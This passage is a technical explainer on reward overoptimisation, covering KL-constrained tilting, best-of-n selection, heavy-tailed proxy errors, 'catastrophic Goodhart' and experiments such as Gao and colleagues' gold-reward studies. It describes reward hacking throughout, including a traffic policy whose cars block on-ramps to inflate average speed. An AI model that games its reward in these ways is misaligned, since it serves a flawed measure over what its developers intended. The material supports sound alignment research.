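The slope of the regression line is a better check on the proxy, since it is still ρσ_V/σ_U among winners. It is harder to estimate from winners because their proxy scores lie so close together. For N = 2,981, estimating the slope with the same precision takes about nine times as many measured winners as random outcomes.

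### Dependent candidates

The √(2 log N) formula assumes that the N scores are independent, but real candidates often resemble each other, such as drafts that differ by a sentence. For dependent Gaussian scores, Biau replaces e_N with the Gaussian width w, the expected maximum of the standardised scores. The winner's expected proxy gain is then exactly σ_U·w. Under any dependence, the variance of the winner's score is at most that of a single candidate's score.

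The simplest case is a common correlation r between every pair of candidates. Each score then consists of a part that all candidates share and a part of its own. Selection can't exploit the shared part, so

w = √(1 − r)·e_N.

With 8,192 candidates and r = 0.5, the width falls from 3.80 to 2.69.

Biau's second case builds each candidate from p yes-or-no decisions, which gives 2^p candidates. Each decision raises or lowers the score by a random Gaussian amount, and the winner is the candidate with the higher-scoring option for every decision. The width is √(2p/π). Thirteen decisions give 8,192 candidates and a width of 2.88. The KL divergence from the uniform distribution when picking the winner is still log N = 9.0 nats, so the KL efficiency is 0.68, compared with 0.90 for independent candidates.

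The number of candidates can be infinite. Suppose the candidates are all the directions in a p-dimensional space, and each one's score is the component of a single random Gaussian vector along that direction. The width is then close to √p. In 13 dimensions it is 3.54, which is less than the width for 8,192 independent candidates.

The target gain is ρσ_V·w if the target's deviation from the regression line is independent of all the candidates' proxy scores. That holds, for example, when the target and the proxy's error have the same pattern of correlation across candidates. Otherwise the gain can be far above or below ρσ_V·w. Suppose the proxy is the target plus an independent error of equal variance, so that ρ = 0.71, and there are 8,192 candidates. If the target scores and errors are all independent across candidates, the gain is 2.69σ_V. If instead the target scores have a correlation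 of 0.9 with each other while the errors are independent, the candidates differ mainly in their errors and the gain drops to 0.36σ_V. If the errors have the correlation of 0.9 and the target scores are independent, most of the error is common to all candidates and doesn't affect which one wins. The gain is then 3.63σ_V, close to the 3.80σ_V of a perfect proxy.

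## What happens when the two scores are not jointly Gaussian

If the proxy and target are jointly Gaussian and positively correlated, more optimisation always raises the expected target. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses this case to object to the common view that optimising any imperfect proxy hard enough ends badly. It describes the proxy as "inefficient, but it's not doomed", because the expected target rises linearly with the proxy.

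The essay's reply is that this depends on the shape of the error. Under the Gaussian model, large errors and large target values both become rare so quickly that a high proxy score usually combines some of each. If both instead have densities proportional to exp(−√|x|), a total of 100 is about 60 times as likely to be split into 100 and 0 as into 50 and 50, so a very high proxy score is either almost all target or almost all error.

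The essay also questions whether errors are independent of the target, because ambitious plans, for example, vary more in value than modest ones and are also harder to judge. It concludes that a normal toy model can be very misleading when used by default. The two sides agree on the mathematics but disagree about whether real scores still resemble the model far from the centre of the base distribution, where optimisation leads.

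### A bend in the regression line

A positive correlation does not settle the matter. Let U be standard normal, let σ_V = 1, and let the expected target at each proxy score be

E[V | U = u] = ρu − c(u² − 1), with c > 0.

The correlation is still ρ, because U and U² − 1 are uncorrelated when U is standard normal. A tilt of strength β moves the mean of U to β and leaves its variance at one, so U² − 1 now averages β². Since K = β²/2,

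target gain = ρβ − cβ² = ρ√(2K) − 2cK.

The first term is the closed form, and the second eventually exceeds it in magnitude. The gain peaks at β = ρ/(2c), where it equals ρ²/(4c), half of what the closed form predicts there. It returns to zero at β = ρ/c and then decreases without bound. By the covariance identity, the proxy and target are uncorrelated under the tilted distribution at the peak.

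With ρ = 0.6 and c = 0.05:

| β | K (nats) | Closed form | Actual target gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 8 | 2.40 | 1.60 |
| 6 | 18 | 3.60 | 1.80 |
| 9 | 40.5 | 5.40 | 1.35 |
| 12 | 72 | 7.20 | 0 |
| 15 | 112.5 | 9.00 | −2.25 |

A developer would have trouble predicting this from base answers. The bend explains 2c² = 0.5% of the target's variance, compared with 36% for the straight line. If the scatter around the curve has constant variance, the developer would need about 500 base answers with measured targets for the estimate of c to be two standard errors from zero. The regression curve turns down only at u = 6, and about one base answer in a billion scores higher than that.

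If c is negative, the line bends upwards and the gain exceeds the closed form at every budget. The correlation therefore determines only the initial slope of the gain in β. The expression ρ√(2K) − 2cK has the same form as the curve Gao and colleagues fitted to their best-of-n experiments.

With the bend, tilting still gives the highest expected proxy score for its KL budget, but this no longer guarantees the highest expected target. In the example, best-of-1,000 raises the target by 1.46, and a tilt with the same KL divergence raises it by 1.47. At 10,000 draws, best-of-n is slightly ahead, with 1.615 against 1.610. It can overtake tilting because the quadratic term lowers the expected target more when the proxy score varies more, and the winner's score varies less than a score drawn from the tilt.

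### What correlation alone guarantees

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studies cases where a correlation breaks down under optimisation. In a traffic simulator, average vehicle speed is correlated with short commutes as long as the cars drive roughly as people do. A policy trained to maximise average speed made its autonomous cars block the motorway on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway then moved freely, while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

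They also prove a guarantee that assumes nothing about the scores except their correlation. It uses the chi-squared divergence,

χ² = E_q[q/p] − 1,

which averages the ratio of new to old probability itself, where KL averages its logarithm. For any distribution q with finite χ², and positive ρ,

target gain/σ_V ≥ (1/ρ) × (proxy gain/σ_U − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)).

To prove the bound, let u and v be the two scores standardised under the base distribution p. The difference u − ρv has mean zero and variance 1 − ρ² under p. Moving from p to q changes the mean of any score by its covariance with q/p under p, which is at most the product of their standard deviations. The standard deviation of q/p is √χ², so the mean of u − ρv under q is at most √((1 − ρ²)χ²). Rearranging gives the bound.

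For a Gaussian proxy, the tilt has χ² = exp(2K) − 1. The proxy gain grows like √K while the penalty grows exponentially, so the bound guarantees a target gain only when K is small. At ρ = 0.6, the guaranteed gain is never more than 0.12σ_V, and no gain is guaranteed beyond 0.42 nats. At 2 nats, the bound only rules out a fall of more than 6.4σ_V, whereas jointly Gaussian scores would give a gain of 1.2σ_V.

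Best-of-n does better by this measure, because it can't multiply any probability by more than n. Mroueh gives its chi-squared divergence as (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), which is 4.3 for n = 10, compared with 15.5 for a tilt at the same KL divergence. The table shows how far each method can go with a Gaussian proxy before the guaranteed gain drops to zero.

| Correlation | Tilt: last useful K (nats) | Best-of-n: last useful n |
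|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 0.42 | 7 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 1.37 | about 57 |
| 0.99 | 2.83 | about 1,070 |

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* asks for the worst case directly: of all targets with correlation ρ, which one does a given q serve worst? With g for the proxy gain in units of σ_U, the answer is

target gain/σ_V ≥ ρg − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − g²).

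Some target attains this minimum, so no better bound follows from the correlation alone. At ρ = 0.6 and 2 nats, the worst case is a loss of 4.4σ_V instead of 6.4σ_V. Both bounds are positive exactly when g² > (1 − ρ²)χ², so the sharper bound doesn't extend the useful range, and the table applies to both.

The worst-case target's regression on the proxy is a straight line minus a multiple of the part of q/p that a straight line can't fit. For a very weak tilt, that part is proportional to u² − 1, so the worst case is the quadratic example with the largest bend the variance allows, c = √((1 − ρ²)/2). For a tilt of 2 nats, the regression falls exponentially at high scores. With ρ = 0.6, an answer whose proxy score is four standard deviations above the mean has a target value 42 standard deviations below the mean. Values this low are compatible with a variance of one and a correlation of 0.6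 because only about one base answer in 30,000 scores that high on the proxy.

Few people would expect a real target to behave like this, so the guarantees are pessimistic. Laidlaw and colleagues show that for any correlation strictly between 0 and 1, there are problems where some policy improves both scores but their bound never rises above zero. They still found the chi-squared penalty useful in practice. In their language-model experiment, which used a large reward model in place of the true target, the base model scored 16.4 and a model trained on the proxy without any penalty scored 9.2. With the best setting of each penalty, the trained model scored 16.9 with chi-squared and 16.8 with KL. The advantage over KL was larger in some of their other environments, such as a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes.

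### Independent errors of other shapes

Correlation between U and V is a weak assumption, and a much stronger one is that U = V + η, where the error η is independent of the target V but need not be Gaussian. The joint density of V and η is then a product, and so is the tilting factor, since exp(βU) = exp(βV) × exp(βη). V and η therefore remain independent after tilting, and each is tilted separately with strength β.

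As in the Gaussian case, an independent additive error in the proxy doesn't change the target gain at a given β and only adds to the KL divergence. So the error can't make the expected target fall under tilting, whatever its distribution, as long as the tilt exists.

The shape of the error distribution determines how quickly the error's contribution to the KL divergence grows with the tilt. The table gives the target gain for a standard normal target and three errors with variance one, so that ρ = 0.71. The errors are a coin flip that adds or subtracts 1, a Gaussian, and a Laplace error, whose density is proportional to exp(−|η|/b).

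| K (nats) | Coin-flip error | Gaussian error | Laplace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 1.70 | 1.41 | 1.03 |
| 8 | 3.82 | 2.83 | 1.28 |

The coin-flip error contributes at most log 2 = 0.69 nats to the KL divergence. Once the tilt has made +1 nearly certain, all further nats go to shifting the target, and the proxy becomes almost as good as a perfect one. With Laplace error, the tilt exists only for β < 1/b, and the error's KL divergence grows without bound as β approaches 1/b. The target gain therefore stays below σ_V²/b, here 1.41, even with an unlimited KL budget. All three proxies have the same correlation with the target, but at 8 nats, tilting by the best one produces three times the target gain of the worst.

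Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if target and error are independent and light-tailed, and the target has no upper bound, the expected target under the optimal policy grows without limit as the KL penalty goes to zero. The error's tail must decay faster than every exponential. Otherwise, as the Laplace case shows, the optimal policy stops existing at some finite β.

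The target's own tail matters too. The ceiling σ_V√(2K) assumes a target whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. Mroueh also considers sub-gamma tails, which lie between Gaussian and exponential. For these, log E[exp(t(V − μ_V))] is at most t²σ_V²/(2(1 − at)) for 0 < t < 1/a, where a is a scale parameter. Repeating the earlier minimisation over t with this bound gives

target gain ≤ σ_V√(2K) + aK.

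For an exponentially distributed target with standard deviation 1, a is 1 and the ceiling at 2 nats is 4. Tilting by the target itself gains 3.5, compared with 2 for a Gaussian target. If a measured gain rises faster than √K, the reason may therefore just be that exceptionally good answers are more common than they would be under a Gaussian.

### Heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues call a score heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than exp(−tx) for every t > 0. For such a proxy, the normalizing constant Z is infinite at every positive β, so the tilted distribution does not exist.

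The penalised objective is still defined, but it has no maximum. Kwa and colleagues prove that for a heavy-tailed proxy with a finite mean, some distributions have an arbitrarily high expected proxy and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. They construct these by moving a little probability far into the tail. Suppose the proxy exceeds x with probability x⁻³ for x ≥ 1. Raising the probability of scores above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% increases the expected proxy by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Raising the probability of scores above a million to 1 in 100,000 gives the same increase with a divergence of 0.0003 nats.

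So few nats can hardly move a light-tailed target. If the target is Gaussian, 0.0003 nats can't change its mean by more than 0.03σ_V. The proxy can therefore rise without limit while the target stays where it was, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. "Catastrophic" here means only that the result is no better than the base model. They also note that many other policies score well, and that which one emerges depends on how training proceeds. A bounded reward prevents the problem.

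Chi-squared divergence is large for such policies. It is about 100,000 and 100 million in the two examples, and the policy with almost no KL divergence has the larger value. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces KL with Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL as a limit and gives more weight to large probability ratios. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is log(1 + χ²). Bounding a Rényi divergence instead of KL keeps the expected reward finite for many heavy-tailed rewards. For a Gaussian tilt, the order-2 divergence is 2K, so bounding it instead of KL does not change the closed form.

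Kwa and colleagues tested whether a real reward model is heavy-tailed. They scored 16,000 answers from Llama 2 7B-chat with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, and found that the rewards were approximately normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would diverge by 13 nats from the base model and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. This is good evidence that a policy can't get extreme rewards from that model while staying close to the base model, though a light-tailed proxy only suggests that the error is light-tailed. Rewards tied to the outside world may be heavy-tailed, as financial returns are.

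### When best-of-n rises, peaks or falls

Best-of-n has a well-defined result even where the tilt doesn't exist, because it uses only the ranking of the scores. Let m(x) be the average target of base answers at percentile x of the proxy. The winner's percentile has density nx^(n−1), so

expected target = ∫₀¹ m(x) × nx^(n−1) dx.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao et al., 2026) uses this formula to prove that the best-of-n curve has no more turning points than m. The curve never falls if m never falls, and it has at most one peak if m rises and then falls. The result for n draws depends mainly on the top 1/n of the ranking, so an experiment with 100 draws gives almost no information about a defect in the top 0.01%.

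Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, state a stronger theorem. It says that for any bounded, non-negative target, the expected target under best-of-n or tilting has at most one turning point, so it can only rise, fall, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The theorem is too strong as stated. Suppose the target is 1 between the 50th and 99th percentiles of the proxy and again above the 99.99th, and 0 elsewhere. Under best-of-n, the expected target rises from 0.49 for a single draw to 0.90 for 10, falls to 0.10 for 1,000, and rises again to almost 1 for 100,000. The four possibilities are exhaustive only when m turns at most once.

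For a bounded target with independent error, Gui and colleagues find three outcomes as n grows:

- With Gaussian error, the expected target keeps rising towards its maximum.
- With Laplace error, it levels off at the mean of the target tilted with strength 1/b, the same limit that the exponential tilt approaches as β tends to 1/b.
- With heavier tails, such as those of Student's t distribution, it returns to the base average, so any early improvement is eventually lost.

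In their simulations with up to 512 draws, t-distributed errors with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom produced a clear peak and decline at all six correlations they tried. A higher correlation delayed and softened the decline but did not prevent it. With 30 degrees of freedom, the curve was still rising at 512 draws, although in theory it must eventually decline.

Kwa and colleagues prove a similar result for selection above a threshold. If the error is heavy-tailed and the target's tail is sufficiently lighter, the expected target returns to the base average as the threshold rises. If the error is independent of the target, the expected target can't fall below that average, because an answer with a higher target value is at least as likely to pass any threshold.

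Heavy tails alone don't cause this collapse. In a bivariate t distribution, both scores are heavy-tailed, yet the regression of one on the other is a straight line, as in the Gaussian case, so best-of-n raises the target in proportion to the proxy. The difference is that under the bivariate t, the target and the error are dependent, and their extreme values tend to occur together. When the discrepancy between goal and measure depends on the goal, the tail of the discrepancy isn't enough to determine the outcome, although *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* treats it as the deciding factor.

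### Errors that are larger for bad answers

Dependence can also do harm when every error is Gaussian. Suppose the error has mean zero at each target value, but its spread varies with the target. Gui and colleagues prove that if the spread is greatest at a single target value, the expected target under best-of-n tends to that value as n grows. If bad answers are the hardest to score, heavy selection therefore returns answers worse than a random draw. In one of their simulated failures, the proxy still ranked pairs of answers correctly 83% of the time.

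Removing some of a proxy's error can reduce the target gain. Let the target be standard normal and the error Gaussian with variance 4, independent of the target. The correlation is 0.45, and a strong enough tilt raises the expected target to any level. Now suppose the judge stops making errors on answers whose target score is more than one standard deviation from the mean. The correlation rises to 0.52. Strong tilting worked with the original proxy only because it overrated excellent answers as often as mediocre ones. With the new proxy, the highest scores come mostly from mediocre answers with large errors, so the expected target tends to 1 as the tilt gets stronger. At β = 1, the gain has already fallen from 1 to 0.46.

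Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse the case where answers are simply right or wrong. Let the proxy scores of right answers be Gaussian with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers Gaussian with μ_w and σ_w. Accuracy first rises and then falls with n if right answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, that is, if μ_c > μ_w and σ_w > σ_c. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

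n = exp((μ_c − μ_w)²/(2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

The number is extremely sensitive to the two spreads. If the means differ by 1 and σ_c = 1, it is about 3,000 when σ_w = 1.25 and about 7 when σ_w = 1.5. It gives only a rough scale for the location of the peak.

Tilting behaves in the same way. It multiplies the odds of a right answer by

exp(β(μ_c − μ_w) − β²(σ_w² − σ_c²)/2),

so the log odds follow the same kind of curve as the target in the quadratic example, with a linear rise and a quadratic penalty. With σ_w = 1.25, the odds peak at 2.4 times their original value when β = 1.8, which takes a model from 50% accuracy to 71%. At β = 3.6 the accuracy is back to 50%, and beyond that it keeps falling.

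Tests by Gui and colleagues give some evidence of how often real reward models have this defect. They tested 13 models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the answers in the top eighth of the proxy ranking were at least as accurate as the average answer. All six exceptions were in code generation. With one of these, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at two draws and had fallen by 6 percentage points at 32. With three others, including Starling-7B, a single random answer was better than any selection, and best-of-32 lowered accuracy by 8 to 17 points. For the other combinations, accuracy could still decline beyond 32 draws, which is only 2.5 nats.

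## Square-root curves measured in language models

The closed form predicts that the target gain grows linearly with √K and that the slope follows from the correlation between proxy and target among the base model's answers. Most experiments with language models provide evidence only about the first prediction. They usually replace the human judge with a large reward model, called a gold reward model, whose scores serve as the target.

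### The predicted slope

With gold scores scaled to unit variance, σ_V is 1 and the closed form becomes

gold gain = √2·ρ × √K.

The slope is 1.41 for a perfect proxy and 0.85 for a correlation of 0.6. For best-of-n, we multiply by the KL efficiency, which gives an average slope of 1.28ρ at n = 2 and 1.34ρ at n = 10,000.

A straight start to the curve is weak evidence for joint Gaussianity, because the gain is proportional to √K at small budgets for almost any pair of scores with a nonzero correlation. Under joint Gaussianity, the curve also stays straight at large budgets.

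The slope depends on whether gold scores are scaled to unit variance within each prompt or across all prompts. Part of the variance across all prompts comes from some prompts being easier than others, and selecting among answers to a single prompt doesn't change how easy that prompt is. If the variance across all prompts is one and half of it lies between prompts, σ_V within a prompt is 0.71 and the slope is ρ instead of 1.41ρ.

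### Many prompts under one tilt strength

Suppose that training uses one β for all prompts and that ρ, σ_U and σ_V differ between them, but that the scores are jointly Gaussian among the answers to each one. A prompt then gains βρσ_Uσ_V and uses β²σ_U²/2 nats. Averaging over prompts gives

gold gain = β·E[ρσ_Uσ_V] and K = β²·E[σ_U²]/2.

Eliminating β,

gold gain = √2 × (E[ρσ_Uσ_V]/√E[σ_U²]) × √K.

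The line is still straight, because every prompt's gain grows with β and every prompt's KL divergence with β², but its slope is no longer √2 times the average correlation. In the earlier example, where σ_U was 1 on half the prompts and 3 on the others and ρ was 0.6 throughout, the slope is 0.76 instead of 0.85. It would be far lower if the proxy were uncorrelated with the target on the prompts where it varies most. With ρ = 0 on the prompts where σ_U is 3, the average correlation is 0.3, and √2 times that is 0.42, but the actual slope is 0.19 because nine tenths of the KL divergence comes from prompts with no gain.

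By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the slope is at most √2 × √E[ρ²σ_V²]. It reaches this value when σ_U is proportional to ρσ_V, so that the proxy's scores vary most on the prompts where they predict the most variation in the target. A proxy that equals the regression prediction on every prompt meets this condition. Rescaling a proxy doesn't change the gain from K nats on a single prompt, but rescaling it by different factors on different prompts can change the slope.

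Best-of-n avoids the issue by using the same n, and therefore the same KL divergence, on every prompt. Its average gain is e_n·E[ρσ_V], regardless of the proxy's spread. In the earlier example, with ρ = 0.6 throughout, the tilt gains 1.20 at an average of 2.5 nats. Best-of-32 also uses 2.5 nats and gains 1.24, even though tilting is more efficient on any single prompt.

### Proxy scores during training

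The first square-root curves for large language models plotted the proxy score. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues trained models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters against preference models, which are reward models fitted to human comparisons. The preference-model score rose approximately linearly with √K during training. The lines were roughly parallel for models of different sizes trained and evaluated with the same preference models.

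They explain the straight line with a series expansion. For a small change in the policy, the KL divergence K is quadratic in the change, while the expected reward is linear in it because the starting model has not yet been optimised for that reward. The reward therefore grows linearly with √K. They suggest that most of the training remains in this small-change regime, because the measured curves stayed roughly straight.

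That conclusion does not necessarily follow, because if the proxy is Gaussian, the proxy gain of a tilt is σ_U√(2K) at every K, and the line would be straight even for a very large change. A budget of 20 nats moves the mean of a Gaussian proxy by 6.3 standard deviations. Bai and colleagues report KL divergences typically below 100 nats, so the changes could still be large.

They also guess that the line may be an upper bound on the reward at a given KL divergence. Mroueh's theorem gives such a bound, a line with slope √2·σ_U, for proxies with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. A trained policy's reward can follow a straight line well below this bound. If the policies were close to the ideal tilt, parallel lines would mean that the preference model's scores vary about as much among a small model's answers as among a large one's.

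It is unclear whether they were close to it. The KL penalty's coefficient was only 0.001, which corresponds to a tilt strength of 1,000, and Bai and colleagues think the penalty had little effect. The points on their curves are successive stages of one training run, and an intermediate stage need not be a tilt.

A straight proxy curve gives no information about the target. To test for overoptimisation, the human comparisons were split in half and a separate preference model was trained on each half. The policy was then optimised against the first model and evaluated with the second. The two scores agreed early in training and then diverged, with the second model giving lower scores. Larger preference models were more robust. Crowdworkers' ratings improved considerably during training but did not match the preference models' predictions. The gap between the two scores probably understates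 overoptimisation, because the two models may share errors.

### Gold scores that rise and fall

Gao and colleagues measured the target directly by using a 6-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of a human judge. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, and tracked the gold score.

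For best-of-n, the gold gain follows

c₁√K − c₂K,

and for reinforcement learning

c₁√K − c₂√K·log √K.

Here c₁ is the linear coefficient and c₂ the second coefficient (α and β in the paper), fitted separately for each method. The best-of-n curve peaks at √K = c₁/(2c₂), with a gain of c₁²/(4c₂). The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at √K = exp(c₁/c₂ − 1), with a gain of c₂ exp(c₁/c₂ − 1).

Gao and colleagues chose these forms by trial and error. They settled on the first one using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then tested it with an experiment up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The new results agreed with the curve.

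The averages are much smoother than the results for any one prompt. For the question of what is full of holes but still holds water, the best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was an answer about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55.

### What the two coefficients mean

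Gao and colleagues think the linear coefficient is lower than the slope of the proxy curve because of regressional Goodhart, and they attribute the second coefficient mostly to extremal Goodhart. An example of extremal Goodhart is a reward model that learns that longer answers are better and keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Consistent with this interpretation, the second coefficient falls smoothly as the proxy model gets larger.

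For best-of-n, the linear coefficient is the slope of the fitted curve at the origin, so under the Gaussian model, dividing it by about 1.3 gives an estimate of ρσ_V.

The reinforcement-learning form does not allow this, because its slope at the origin is infinite. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the form probably fails there, and chose it because alternatives with a finite slope extrapolated worse or needed another parameter. In this form c₁ is the gain at K = 1 nat, and measuring K in bits would change its size relative to the proxy slope. They also found that c₁ could be held constant across proxy sizes for reinforcement learning, whereas for best-of-n it varied with size. The correlation is a property of the proxy and the base distribution, so it is the same for both methods. The two linear coefficients therefore can't both measure it, unless the efficiency of reinforcement learning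 happens to change with proxy size in a way that cancels the change in correlation.

The downturn rules out joint Gaussianity with a positive correlation. For best-of-n, it also shows where the Gaussian assumption fails, because best-of-n only selects among the base model's answers by proxy rank. If the average gold score falls as n grows, then on at least some prompts a higher proxy score must go with a lower gold score among the highest-ranked answers. The regression of gold score on proxy score bends downwards there, as in the quadratic example.

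An independent error with heavy tails could also produce a peak, and Gao and colleagues allow for noise that isn't Gaussian. But independent error can lower the gold score no further than the base average, while the fitted curves eventually go below that average and keep falling.

The proxy curves also depart from the Gaussian prediction. For a Gaussian proxy, the KL efficiency of best-of-n rises slowly with n, so the proxy gain plotted against √K should bend very slightly upwards. The measured best-of-n curves bend slightly downwards, enough that a straight line did not fit well. Averaging over prompts can't explain this, since every prompt has the same n. The curves probably bend downwards because the highest proxy scores are closer together than those of a Gaussian.

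Two further experiments varied the amount of data and the size of the policy. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. In the closed form, a smaller gain at the same KL divergence means a smaller ρσ_V. One possible cause is that a better model's answers vary less in quality.

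Gao and colleagues also use the reinforcement-learning form to estimate the benefit of collecting fresh human data during training. They assume that k rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, contribute equal amounts of √K, and that these amounts add up. The gold gain is then higher by c₂√K·log k, a prediction they did not test. Fresh data thus reduces the loss from the second coefficient and leaves the linear coefficient unchanged. Adding √K across rounds is reasonable in the Gaussian picture, where √(2K) is the length of a step and successive steps in the same direction add.

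### Why reinforcement learning uses more KL

In these experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, and its gold score peaked at a larger KL divergence. The ideal tilt would instead need slightly fewer nats than best-of-n. The saving can be even smaller for a uniformly distributed proxy, where Khalaf and colleagues find that a variant of best-of-n with a random number of draws uses at most 0.007 nats more than the optimal tilt. The extra KL must therefore come from the difference between the trained policy and the tilt.

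Part of it may come from the changes that Gao and colleagues describe, which use KL without affecting either score. In the geometric picture, such changes turn the policy's step away from the proxy's direction. At an angle of 60°, the policy gains half as much as the tilt at the same KL divergence, and it needs four times as many nats to match the tilt's gain. Three quarters of its KL divergence comes from changes that don't affect the reward, such as a drift in style or formatting.

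They also report that KL grows with log n for best-of-n and roughly with the square of the number of training steps for reinforcement learning. A policy that moved along the proxy's direction at constant speed would also show quadratic growth, since K is half the squared distance, so quadratic growth isn't wasteful in itself.

If the additional changes affect neither score, the two methods should give the same curve when gold score is plotted against proxy score, since that plot doesn't involve K. The curves do look much more alike in this plot, but they don't coincide. Reinforcement learning initially needs a larger increase in the proxy score to reach the same gold score, and later reaches a higher peak gold score than best-of-n. Some of the additional changes must therefore affect the gold score, lowering it at first and raising it later.

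The experiments with a KL penalty support the same conclusion. The penalty raised the policy's proxy score at a given KL divergence, bringing the policy closer to the ideal tilt. In the Gaussian model the gold score should then rise too, but it did not measurably improve at a given divergence. For the gold score, the penalty acted much like early stopping, making training settle at a smaller divergence. The extra proxy score seems to have come from the reward model's errors. Gao and colleagues warn that the result for the penalty may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

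They conclude that KL divergence is a good measure of optimisation within one method but a poor one for comparing methods. The closed form gives the target gain from an exponential tilt with KL divergence K, and a reinforcement-learning run with the same K can involve much less optimisation than the tilt.

### How preference data limits the gain

In the Gaussian model ρ is fixed, and the gain grows without limit as the budget increases. But a real proxy is learned from a finite number of human comparisons. Aouad and colleagues ask how large a gain is possible with M comparisons, however one uses them.

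In their model, there is a large universe of possible answers, each with an independent Gaussian gold score of variance σ². A prompt makes each answer admissible with probability p, independently of the others. A small p means that different prompts have few suitable answers in common, so that comparisons collected for one prompt help little with another. A policy that has seen M comparisons and stays within K nats of a base policy that ignores the scores then satisfies

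gold gain ≤ σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The first term in the minimum gives the familiar ceiling. The second term comes from counting the answers compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which at most 2pM are admissible on average. The data contain no information about any other answer, so its expected score is the mean. The policy therefore can't do better than picking the best of about 2pM answers using their exact scores, and the expected maximum of that many Gaussian scores is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

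Suppose that p is 1%. With 600 comparisons, the ceiling stops rising at 2.6 nats, where it is 2.3σ. With 300,000 comparisons, it stops rising at 8.7 nats, where it is 4.2σ. Five hundred times as much data raises the maximum gain by a factor of 1.8.

Aouad and colleagues also show that this growth rate is achievable. M comparisons are enough to compare every pair among √(2M) answers and so rank them all. For large budgets, choosing by this ranking gains at least about σ√(2·min{K, log(p√(2M))}), which is within a factor of √2 of the ceiling when p is fixed. The same holds if the labels are noisy. They recommend a KL budget of about log(pM), because a smaller one wastes information and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

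To test the dependence on M, they used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, 300 per training prompt. They then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and scored each answer with both models. They applied best-of-n for n up to 8,192, and separately reweighted the same answers by an exponential tilt. For each proxy they recorded the highest average gold gain across optimisation strengths, then fitted these maxima with a constant plus a multiple of some function of M.

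The table gives the share of variance explained (R²) for the smallest proxy. Exact labels always mark the answer with the higher gold score as better. Noisy labels do so with a probability that depends on the difference between the two gold scores, and about a third of them differ from the exact labels.

| Labels | Method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
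| Exact | Tilting | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| Noisy | Tilting | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |

The gain clearly grows much more slowly than √M. The data for this proxy do not distinguish √(log M) from log M, because between 600 and 300,000 comparisons a plot of one against the other deviates from a straight line by at most 4% of its total rise. For the two larger proxies with exact labels, √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variance and fit significantly better than log M with both methods.

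These results support the shape of the law more than the mechanism behind it. None of the evaluation prompts appeared in training, so the proxies had to generalise, which the theory represents only through the single number p. Nobody measured p, and the fitted constants absorb it. The Gaussian model also allows a simpler reading. If a proxy's gold curve was still rising at 8,192 draws, the recorded maximum is the gain at that point, which the closed form puts at 3.80ρσ_V. For such proxies, the fit would describe how the correlation improves with data and wouldn't be evidence of a plateau in K.

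The theory's plateau does not contradict the closed form, because the proxy in that theory is not Gaussian. That proxy gives the same score to every answer absent from the comparisons, and only a limited number of answers score differently. Once the policy has moved all its probability to the best of these, a larger budget has no further effect.

Aouad and colleagues also checked whether gold scores are Gaussian among the answers to a single prompt. For four prompts chosen without regard to the scores, every distribution had a longer tail on the low side, with skewness between −0.75 and −0.22. Exceptionally good answers were probably rarer than in a Gaussian with the same variance, which would make large gains harder to achieve than the closed form implies.

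### Measuring the correlation first

Neither Gao and colleagues nor Aouad and colleagues report the correlation between proxy and gold scores among base answers, so one can't check their slopes against √2·ρ. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, do make this comparison, for very small budgets. They prove that for tilting with well-behaved scores of any shape,

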